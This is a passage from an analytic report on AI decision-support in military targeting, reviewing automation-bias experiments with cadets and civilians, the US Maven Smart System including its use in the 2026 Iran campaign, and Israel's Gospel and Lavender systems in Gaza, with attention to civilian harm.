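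Some critics conclude that machines cannot reliably recognise people who are out of the fight. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* objects that they treat reliability as a simple, easily obtained measure. The objection applies equally to supporters' claims. A detector might recognise nearly every actor who raises both arms on a sunny test range but miss a wounded man in a trench at dusk. Roberson and colleagues give no figure for surrender in either setting.

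## The West Point aircraft-identification experiment and related tests

Most proposals for protective software leave the decision to fire with a person. That protects civilians only if the person notices when the software is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to trust software too much, can make people miss its errors, while algorithm aversion, the opposite tendency, can make them reject correct advice. Training against one can make the other worse. For example, a gunner who has learned to distrust software may ignore a correct warning that the figure in a doorway is a child.

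Few controlled experiments have tested military personnel for either mistake. The most detailed recent one took place in May 2025 at West Point, the US Army's officer academy.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Kahn and colleagues, whose paper also contains the disputed account of Flight 655, compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 civilians from an earlier survey in nine countries. To match the cadets, the researchers included only civilians aged 25 or younger who had attended university.

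Participants had to say whether an aircraft was friendly or enemy from the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They first practised on five aircraft, with no time limit and immediate feedback. They then identified ten test aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and part of the picture hidden. The first five pictures showed enough to work out the answer. The last five were harder, and sometimes one of the three features was completely hidden.

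After giving an answer, participants usually received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then keep their answer or change it. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still being tested. In one of the nine conditions, participants got no advice because their team supposedly could not reach them.

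To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues counted how often people given AI advice on the five easier aircraft switched to a wrong answer. Cadets did so in 3.9% of trials (20 of 516) and civilians in 9.0% (143 of 1,592). The researchers also used a statistical model to estimate the rates for only the trials in which the advice was wrong, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. The estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, with margins of error that do not overlap (4.4% to 12.1% and 15.0% to 21.3%).

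Cadets changed their answer more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when it was described as still undergoing testing (4.6%). Whether it was described as an AI or a human made no significant difference. The matched civilians did not respond significantly to either description. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, similarly found that participants in a 41-person target-detection task were more willing to follow an aid presented as expert and highly confident.

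In the experiment, the researchers set the accuracy of the advice independently of the description, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more reliable than the other. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as well-judged trust, which it would be if the description were true. But a manufacturer's exaggerated claims could have the same effect on an operator as a good test record.

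### What the percentages count

The 3.9% rate overstates how well the cadets worked as a safeguard, because about half of the trials behind it had correct advice, which could not mislead anyone. The rate therefore roughly doubles when the model includes only wrong advice.

Even 8.3% is not the share of the AI's errors that got past the cadets. It leaves out those who had already chosen the wrong answer before they saw the advice. When wrong advice agreed with them they had no reason to switch, so the study did not count them as biased. In the practice round, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and civilians 52%. If their first answers in the easier trials were just as good, 100 pieces of wrong advice would have led to roughly these results:

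| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before seeing the advice | 23 | 48 |
| Right at first, then switched to the wrong answer | 8 | 18 |
| Right at first and stayed right | 69 | 34 |

By this estimate, the cadets would have caught about seven in ten of the AI's errors and the civilians about one in three. The true figures may be lower, because the practice round had no time limit. The result is the same for someone on the ground whether the operator deferred to the AI or made the same mistake independently.

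The algorithm aversion result has a more serious problem. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. They conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice.

The counts do not support this. The 236 cadets each saw five easier aircraft, which makes 1,180 trials, and four of the nine conditions involved an AI. About 524 trials should therefore have included AI advice, close to the 516 in the paper. The 516 must include nearly every trial with AI advice, even those in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. The advice was correct in about half of the 516, or about 258 trials. The paper counts 229 rejections, which is almost all of those 258.

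But if cadets were right 77% of the time, only about 59 of the 258 trials began with a wrong answer. The other 170 or so "rejections" must come from cadets who already had the right answer and kept it. The same calculation suggests that at least 330 of the civilians' 718 rejections were also cases of agreement.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than distrustful of the AI. That caveat doesn't cover people who agreed with the AI from the start. The experiment therefore gives no usable rate of algorithm aversion and no good evidence that soldiers ignore correct advice more often than they follow wrong advice.

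### Why the cadets did better

The finding on automation bias is sounder, but its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training in military decisions and in AI probably helped, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were more sceptical of AI than the civilians were. When asked whether AI is on balance more accurate than humans, cadets disagreed by a margin of seven percentage points, while civilians agreed by a margin of 27.

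One rival explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. The civilians' 52% accuracy was barely above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, so switching is hardly a bias. Cadets who could identify the aircraft themselves had less reason to defer.

The cadets' advantage remained after the model adjusted for practice scores. But each practice score was based on only five aircraft, and someone who guesses every time has about a 19% chance of getting four or five right. The score is therefore a poor measure of how well a person could identify aircraft, and adjusting for it can't fully remove the effect of skill.

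The dates are an even bigger problem. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after millions of people had seen chatbots give wrong answers in a confident tone. Because the two groups' dates don't overlap, no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of West Point from the effect of those three years. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft takes no knowledge of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. The task does not require such knowledge, but the experiment measures trust in the adviser, which could well have changed.

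The groups also differed in nationality and sex: 72% of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the civilians. Testing American students in the same month as the cadets would have removed much of the doubt. To find out whether training works, researchers would have to give it to a randomly chosen half of the cadets and then test all of them.

*Leading the Convoy*, an earlier study, had a similar problem. It compared 29 people from special operations forces, whose average age was 38, with 126 students, whose average age was 19, on which they relied on when a human and an automated aid disagreed. Any difference between the groups could come from age as easily as from military experience.

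### A little knowledge of AI

The matched civilians came from Horowitz and Kahn's (2023) *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, which ran the same aircraft test with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Japan, Sweden, China and Russia. Horowitz and Kahn expected the effect of knowledge about AI to change direction as people learned more.

According to Horowitz and Kahn, people with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to reject its advice. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those with the most knowledge. The researchers compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their competence. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could make operators trust software too much.

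Kahn and colleagues argue that cadets are further along this curve than young civilians. Their own model gives little support for this, because knowledge and experience of AI had no significant effect once they accounted for whether someone was a cadet. The large survey also probably included few real experts, since only 25 of its 9,000 respondents answered both of its quiz questions about AI correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets.

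### Random advice about whether to kill

In the West Point experiment, the evidence stayed in view. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found in two experiments, reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, that people defer to AI much more when the evidence has disappeared.

The participants played the operator of an armed drone. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them images of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike. Participants then saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, all with a symbol marking the people there as enemies or civilians. One picture reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory which symbol it had. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile.

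The robot said at the start that it could be wrong. In fact its advice was random, and it disagreed with the participant half the time.

| | 135 students, in a laboratory | 423 US adults, online |
|---|---|---|
| Initial answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct answers after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

A humanlike appearance made little difference. The students reacted in the same way to a physical robot and to a projected one. Online, people changed their answer in 65% of disagreements with a plain machine that gave its verdict in a text box, compared with 68% for the humanoid. Ordinary targeting software may therefore have the same effect on its users, even without a face.

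Whether it is wise to give in depends on how good the adviser is. Suppose a person is right with probability *h* and the adviser with probability *a*, and that they make their mistakes independently. When they disagree on a choice between two answers, the probability that the adviser is right is

*a*(1 − *h*) ÷ [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)].

For a person who is right 72% of the time, like the average student in the first experiment, this gives:

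| Adviser's accuracy | Chance that the adviser is right when the two disagree |
|---|---|
| 50% (random) | 28% |
| 72% | 50% |
| 90% | 78% |

Giving in to an adviser that was right 90% of the time would have saved lives in the simulation. The participants' mistake was to assume that the robot was good at the task. In the online experiment, they rated its ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, although nobody had told them whether any of its answers were right.

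Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures, and none of the participants took part as a soldier. The task tests memory, and participants are more likely to defer to the AI because they cannot look again. An analyst who reads only the translation of an intercepted call is in a similar position.

Two details are more encouraging. Participants were less likely to change their minds if they had first identified the people as civilians, so they resisted advice to kill more than advice to spare. They also changed their minds more often when they felt unsure. Students who changed their answer had rated their initial confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept it.

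### Cadets who trusted their own eyes

Confidence may also explain why the labels made no significant difference to the Australian officer cadets in the 2024 test. They were very confident in their decisions even when wrong, and more confident with the blurred video than with the clear one.

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues also infer that the cadets hesitated to shoot. They report that with clear video, decisions were correct 96% of the time when the right choice was to hold fire and 69% when it was to shoot. These figures are hard to reconcile with their statistical model, in which cadets held fire only 32% of the time when they saw the oddly shaped camera. They also don't match the overall score of 78%, because about half of the clips called for each choice, which would make the average about 83%.

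The numbers fit if 96% of the cadets' decisions to hold fire were right and 69% of their decisions to shoot were right. In that case, nearly a third of the shots hit someone holding a camera or a phone, which would mean the cadets were too quick to fire.

Together with Holbrook's results, this suggests that people rely on software when they are unsure and overlook it when they feel sure, whether or not they are right. If so, a warning would have the least effect on operators who are confident but mistaken, like the team that followed Zemari Ahmadi through Kabul.

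### Live fire and rifle-mounted identification

Before image recognition, armies worked on electronic devices to prevent soldiers from shooting their own side. A unit on the rifle sends a signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If there is no reply, the target may be an enemy, a civilian, or a comrade with a broken transponder, so the device protects civilians only if the soldier remembers that a missing reply does not identify an enemy.

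*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, a Virginia Tech thesis, reports a test of this kind in which twelve serving military police soldiers fired real ammunition from M16 rifles. The rifles were fitted with an identification system that was right either every time or only 60% of the time, and the soldiers wore goggles that let through different amounts of light. Both the goggles and the reliability of the system had significant effects. One strength of the test is that the soldiers made their decisions with loaded weapons, but twelve people are too few for precise error rates.

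Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises three experiments from a Canadian defence project on how people come to trust such devices. Users' trust did not always match the system's reliability, but it guided how much they used the system. The third experiment tested different ways of displaying the system's reliability. Participants were better at telling friend from enemy with a graphic that degraded as reliability fell. They also relied on the system more appropriately when this information was part of the main display rather than shown separately.

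### What senior officers say they trust

Surveys reach more senior people than experiments do. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, most of them aged 36 to 55. They read nine versions of a fictional war in which the US Army used a new AI technology, and rated how much they trusted it. The versions varied at random in features such as purpose, precision, degree of human control, number of civilian casualties and who regulated the technology.

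On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' average trust was 0.59 for moderately precise technology and 0.70 for the most precise. They also trusted the technology more when a human kept some control and when international rules applied. Officers trusted AI more for gathering intelligence (0.68) and protecting forces (0.66) than for strikes.

That last preference could be a problem because intelligence software can supply the reasons for a strike, as happened with the mistranslated phone calls in Gaza. An officer may question a recommended target but be less careful about the information behind it.

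The survey measures attitudes, which may not predict what an officer will approve. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers can support using systems they don't trust. An operation may need the system, or a superior may expect them to use it. The surveyed officers also knew how precise the hypothetical technology was, whereas in a real headquarters they might have to rely on the supplier's claims.

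### Measures that might reduce errors

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, recommend a combination of training, design and procedures. They draw on case studies of Tesla's driver assistance, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and US Army and Navy air defences. Case studies can show how an accident happened but can't measure how much a given remedy would help.

The Canadian result is the most direct evidence from a combat task that changing the display can help. The benefit depends on the display showing the system's reliability accurately, and a reliability figure measured on a test range may not hold in a city.

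To make people think first, Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation before the advice appears, or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overtrust, though the task was planning healthy meals. Recording a first answer is not enough. Holbrook's participants had to do that, and rate their confidence, before they heard from the robot, and most still gave in when it disagreed.

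A 2025 research review that Kahn and colleagues cite favours designs that make users verify the software's output for themselves. Explanations from the software can backfire if they are too simple or too hard to follow, especially with users who know little about AI. In targeting, verifying the output takes time, which reduces the speed that armies want from the software.

Showing trainees a few failures could make them distrust the software altogether, as many of the Australian cadets did. Trainees would probably need to see enough right and wrong advice to learn when the system fails, such as in poor light or with unfamiliar objects. None of these experiments compared such a course with ordinary training.

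### Conditions that no laboratory reproduces

In the West Point, Australian and Holbrook experiments, the software's advice was wrong about as often as it was right. An army would knowingly buy only a more accurate system, and its users would see fewer errors and have less practice at catching them. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues discuss, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. The experiments may therefore understate how often users of accurate software would miss its errors.

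The number of recommendations an officer reviews also matters. Suppose an officer reviews 200 a day, 5% of them are wrong, and the officer catches seven in ten errors, roughly the estimate for the cadets. The officer would still approve three wrong targets a day. With 20 recommendations a day, it would be about two a week. This assumes the officer is as attentive at the 200th recommendation as at the first, which is unlikely at the end of a long shift; the whole West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes. Some reports from Gaza, which others dispute, describe approvals that took only seconds.

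Operators in war may also never learn they were wrong, particularly if the military counts the dead as fighters. Holbrook's participants got no feedback either, but the Australian cadets could often see for themselves when a label was wrong.

Participants in a laboratory experiment don't expect to live with having killed someone. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe "moral buffering", the tendency to shift some of the blame onto a system so that a bad outcome is easier to bear. This could make operators defer to the system more in combat than they do in a simulation. Fear of killing a child could equally make them check more carefully, and a task with imaginary victims can't show which effect is stronger.

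The experiment also left out the effect of rank, since participants decided alone, with no superior waiting for an answer. A junior officer who doubts a recommendation may have to explain the delay to a commander who wants the target hit before it moves. Kahn and colleagues note that procedures can also require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. Training those staff to resist automation bias would then achieve little, because they would be following orders.

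## The Maven Smart System in the US military

The Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir, is the US military's main software for finding targets and planning attacks. It is a decision-support system, so a person is supposed to decide on each strike, but its users face far more material than the participants in any experiment. In May 2025 Vice Admiral Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial pictures for the US government, spoke of "millions of detects" a day (Whitworth, 2025, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*).

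### From drone video to a targeting platform

Project Maven began because US drones in Iraq and Afghanistan recorded more video than analysts could watch. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel at the Pentagon, wanted AI to review the footage first. A colleague paid a start-up $120,000 for a demonstration model that put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. The demonstration impressed the deputy secretary of defense, who approved the project in April 2017. This account comes from *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

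By the end of 2017 the team had sent its first models to Somalia. The special forces there found the software useless and disconnected it. They later saw some value in it, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom everyone watching the video had missed.

Google supplied some of Project Maven's early algorithms but did not renew its contract after employees protested in 2018. Palantir built a single screen to show the project's video, data and detections, and this screen became the Maven Smart System. In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used it to send the Ukrainians the approximate locations of possible targets, as many as 267 in one day.

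The name Maven now refers to two systems. Breaking Defense (2025) describes NGA Maven as a tool for analysing images. The Maven Smart System is the platform where staff view what that tool detects alongside other intelligence and plan strikes. The published accuracy figures are mostly for image recognition, while the best-known claims about speed are about the platform.

### Where a person has to act

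The platform puts drone video, satellite pictures, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. In 2024 the US command for the Middle East connected it to 179 data sources, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. The table draws on that explainer and on *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of the 18th Airborne Corps for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

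| Step | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Draws a yellow box around a possible target in a picture or video | An analyst confirms or rejects the label |
| Choosing | Shows other intelligence about the object and keeps the target list | Staff decide whether it is a lawful target and how urgent it is |
| Matching | Ranks the aircraft or guns that could hit it by time, distance and fuel | A user picks one |
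| Approving | Passes the request up the chain of command | A commander approves or refuses |
| Firing | Sends the order to the unit | The unit attacks |
| Assessing | Shows video of the result and stores the damage report | An analyst judges the damage |

The law and military procedure require humans to make these decisions, but the software lets them make some very quickly. One officer told Manson how he agreed with the algorithm's conclusions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." This may be harmless if the officer is confirming that an object is a tank and someone else examines the target properly before the strike, but it is dangerous if later reviewers assume the officer has already done that. Public accounts don't show how long each person takes or how often anyone refuses.

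Whitworth said that the president, the defense secretary and the commanders they delegate it to are responsible for positive identification, which means judging that a target is what the military thinks it is. A former senior defense official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) worried that the Pentagon could start "doing targeting off of it" instead of having people review the software's targets. General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps during its early support for Ukraine, expects all of this to become automated eventually.

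### What language models add

Palantir began offering Anthropic's language model Claude on classified networks in late 2024. According to CSIS, the model's main additions to Maven are letting analysts ask questions in ordinary language and looking for patterns across thousands of detections over time. It can also suggest courses of action and search the rules on sharing intelligence with allies.

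In the war against Iran, commanders could use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. After an attack, it could go through the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) adds that Claude drafted a legal justification for each strike. The Pentagon has since turned to other suppliers after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the model's use.

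The legal drafts deserve the most caution, because a lawyer who receives a fluent argument for a strike has to work out what it omits, such as the age of the intelligence or a clinic next door. A draft that also gave the case against the strike would be a more useful check. Much of what is public about these functions comes from Palantir's own documents and demonstrations or from anonymous officials, and none of it includes an error rate.

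### How accurate the image recognition is

The published figures vary widely.

| When | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| A week into the first combat trials, around the end of 2017 | About 80% accuracy for people, vehicles and building types | Trajectory Magazine |
| Early use | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| First models, in new terrain and uncertain conditions | Below 30%, at times below 10% | Bot Mutiny |
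| Pentagon data published in 2024 | About 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts; below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility | Livingstone |

The 80% figure comes from Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, which repeats an early press report. The lowest figures come from Manson's book, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

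These percentages may not measure the same thing. The 60%, like the 70% reported for HALO's mine-detection software, could be either the system's precision or the share of real objects that it finds and identifies correctly.

Software with the lower score can still be useful because it can examine all the footage. If analysts have time for a tenth of the footage and recognise 84% of the objects in it, they find 8.4% of everything the drones recorded, compared with 60% for the software. This is a good reason to use Maven to decide where analysts should look, but not to trust a label that an analyst hasn't checked, especially in fog or dust.

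The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a newer accuracy figure. In his speech, Whitworth reported an 80% improvement in latency, the time the models take to process a picture, and the accreditation of two models. GovCIO Media & Research's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis* quotes him on having many more models, tailored to different situations, so that the agency can identify targets more accurately, but gives no accuracy figure. Image recognition has improved a great deal since 2024, so the current system is probably more than 60% accurate, but outsiders can't tell how much more, or in what weather.

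Probasco found that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps switched off algorithms when their accuracy dropped, and worked with the developers to improve one that did worse as the weather changed. This form of human control depends on soldiers being able to see the errors. In 2021 an experimental Air Force targeting program, separate from Maven, was right about 25% of the time while its confidence rating was 90%, so an operator who relied on that rating would have had no reason to switch the program off.

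### Twenty people instead of 2,000

Cukor has said that before such software, analysts spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Most of Maven's gain in speed comes from cutting the time spent collecting data.

The best-known measure comes from Scarlet Dragon, the exercises in which the 18th Airborne Corps developed the system. Probasco reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people performed as well as the US cell of more than 2,000 people that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. Whitworth and many others have since repeated the comparison.

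The result compares an exercise with a war. The Scarlet Dragon teams started with simulations and worked up to firing live rounds at practice targets, where there were no civilians to misidentify. Probasco studied how the Army developed the software, and doesn't explain how the corps measured performance or give error rates for either cell. The result is good evidence that far fewer people can process targets, but it provides little evidence about whether they choose the right ones.

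Army leaders want units to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to reject targets. If a cell of 20 divided that work equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. If two people had to look at every target, each pair would have 36 seconds. Thirty-six seconds may be enough to dismiss an obvious false alarm, but it is hardly enough to find out who lives in a house.

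### The war against Iran and the spread of the system

On February 28, 2026, the United States began an air and missile campaign against Iran called Operation Epic Fury. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. The White House said on April 8 that they had struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of over 340 a day. These included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets.

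*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credits Maven with helping to strike all 13,000 targets. That help could range from discovering a hidden launcher to displaying an air base that had been on a list for years. Many Iranian installations were fixed and poorly concealed, so some of the speed of the strikes may reflect preparation before the war. The administration described all the targets as legitimate, but journalists documented destroyed civilian buildings, including a school in Minab that US forces hit on the first day.

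The system has spread quickly, according to officials. In May 2025, Whitworth said that NGA Maven had 20,000 active users and was available to every service and combatant command. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number of Maven users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 that September. Many of these users may never work with targets, since the platform also shows information such as weather and the positions of friendly troops.

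Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered in a memo of March 9, 2026 that the Maven Smart System become a "program of record" by the end of September, which gives it its own line in the defence budget. The Pentagon had already raised the contract's ceiling from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion. Bloomberg (2026) reports that Feinberg's memo also promised rigorous testing standards and clear responsibility for performance. NATO bought a version in 2025, and Poland signed a contract in November 2026 (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

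### Better identification and more strikes

Palantir told journalists in November 2026 that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, and TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes civilian protection as a new focus for the company. One member of the Maven team claimed that the ten people killed in Kabul in 2021 would be alive if the military had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. Another told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human", but the Pentagon's figures from 2024 contradict this claim.

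Suppose, though, that the software does make identification more accurate. Wrongful strikes can still increase if it also leads to more attacks, as in the earlier example of the misidentified vehicles. Their number is

wrongful strikes = total strikes × share misidentified.

| | Total strikes | Share misidentified | Wrongful strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| With the software | 400 | 5% | 20 |
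| Share needed to stay at 10 with 400 strikes | 400 | 2.5% | 10 |
| Share needed to stay at 10 with 1,000 strikes | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |

To prevent an increase, the error rate has to fall by at least the same factor as the number of strikes rises.

Correct strikes also kill bystanders. If each wrongful strike kills five civilians and half of the correct strikes kill one each, the 100 strikes cause 95 deaths, 50 from wrongful strikes and 45 from correct ones. The 400 strikes cause 290 deaths, 100 from wrongful strikes and 190 from correct ones, so most of the deaths in the larger campaign come from attacks on real targets.

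*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept, provides a rough real-world comparison of alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven arrived in December 2017. Bot Mutiny gives the counts.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
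| Strikes reported to have harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The rise in strikes therefore accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

These numbers don't show that Maven caused the deaths. In 2017 the Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia and let lower-ranking officers approve them. The number of strikes that used Maven is classified, and it may have been small at first because the special forces had disconnected the software. The same problems weaken any claim that Maven made these strikes safer, and Shabibi found no evidence that it did.

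One case from Syria shows how better detection can increase harm. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim. If his account is true, Maven detected the vehicle correctly, and that detection led to an attack on civilians.

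### Time for checks, or a shorter war

Supporters can fairly reply that speed doesn't have to mean more strikes. If a target needed ten hours of staff work, Cukor's estimate implies that about 9 hours 42 minutes would go to collecting data and 18 minutes to analyzing it. Software that made the collecting ten times as fast would cut the total to about 76 minutes. The staff could use the remaining 8 hours 44 minutes to look for civilians, or to process almost seven more targets with 18 minutes of analysis each.

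CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without making the judgment worse. That is possible only if someone makes sure the time saved is used to consider decisions carefully. However, Livingstone cites reports that in early 2026 the Pentagon cut the staff of its civilian protection centre by about 90% and reduced the team assessing civilian casualties in the Middle East command from ten people to one.

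Fast strikes might also end a war sooner. US officials argue that hitting Iranian forces continuously kept them from rebuilding. In the equation, the total number of strikes is the daily number multiplied by the length of the war in days. A slow campaign of ten strikes a day for 100 days, with 10% of targets misidentified, would result in 100 wrongful strikes. A campaign of 40 strikes a day with a 5% error rate would result in two wrongful strikes a day, so its total would be lower only if it lasted under 50 days. A short war also spares civilians from hunger, displacement and attacks by the other side, which the equation does not include.

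If an army has a fixed list of targets and works through it faster, the total number of targets doesn't rise, and a lower error rate is a clear gain. But software that writes a new list after each round of damage reports makes it easy to keep striking. No one can count on a short war, either. Stanley himself said in September 2026 that the Pentagon had underestimated the length of past wars and needed to prepare for fights of 90, 120 or 180 days.

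### The data that would decide it

To test whether Maven reduces harm, researchers would need a record of every strike showing whether software first flagged the target, how long people spent checking it, who approved it, what the weapon hit and how many civilians died. They would also need records of the targets that people rejected, because reviewers who never reject a target are probably not checking carefully. They could then compare strikes with and without the software, against similar targets and under the same rules of engagement, but they would also need to compare the total number of strikes.

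The platform probably holds some of this already, since requests and damage reports pass through it. Information on the victims is harder to get because the military's own files are likely to miss misidentified civilians, so investigators would have to visit the sites or interview survivors. In a report required by Congress, the Pentagon has accepted that two US attacks in Yemen in 2025 killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Adding the software's role to each entry in such a report would make the comparison possible. Brian Hudson goes further in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), calling for a rule that requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm.

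The Pentagon could do some of the testing without new strikes by running the current software on archived video of past attacks in which investigators later established who died. Analysts who don't know the outcomes could review half of the cases with the software and half without it. The Pentagon could then publish how many civilians they would have attacked in each half.

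## Israel's target-recommendation systems in Gaza

The war in Gaza began on October 7, 2023, when Hamas-led fighters attacked southern Israel, killed around 1,200 people and abducted about 240. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) retells an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting two days after the attack. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported that the army had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000. Halevi answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. By November 10 the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014.

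Software helped fill the gap. As with Maven, it recommended targets and a person approved each strike. The public knows more about the approvals in Gaza than about those involving Maven, because Israeli soldiers have described them to journalists, nearly always anonymously.

### Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy

Press reports often treat the Israeli systems as one machine, but they do different jobs.

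| System | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) | Satellite pictures, intercepted communications, sensor data | Buildings and other sites that may have a military use |
| Lavender | Contacts, group chats, phone and address changes, files on known militants | A score for how likely a person is to belong to an armed group |
| Where's Daddy | The movements of people already on a list | An alert when one of them enters the family home |

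Of these systems, Gospel is the most similar to Maven. The Washington Post reported in December 2024, in an article reprinted by the NZ Herald, that one of Gospel's image-recognition programs searched thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide digging for buried rockets. This cut a week of work to 30 minutes. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, has said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year and that the machine produced 100 a day.

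*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site, made Lavender and Where's Daddy public. Lavender added a person's name to a list, Where's Daddy sent an alert when that person came home, and an officer then marked the house for bombing.

### Scoring a person

A score for membership of an armed group cannot be checked or tested in the way that an image-recognition label can. If software labels a truck as a rocket launcher, the label is either right or wrong, and someone can often find out by taking a closer look. Developers can also test the software on photographs of vehicles they have already identified.

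Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist in Berlin, says in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the news site netzpolitik.org, that Lavender uses a method called positive-unlabelled learning. The developers start with a small number of confirmed militants, the "positives". They have no list of confirmed civilians, so everyone else in Gaza is "unlabelled", including some militants. The program scores each person from 1 to 100 by how closely their data resemble those of the confirmed militants. Someone then sets a threshold, and the people who score above it become potential targets.

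Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant can raise a person's score, as can changing phones or addresses often. Innocent people do these things much more during a war. Suppose that in peacetime half of all militants and 5% of other residents change phones every few months. Changing phones that often then multiplies the odds that someone is a militant by ten. If war raises the shares to 90% and 60%, it multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Unless someone retrains the program, it will keep giving frequent phone changes their peacetime weight.

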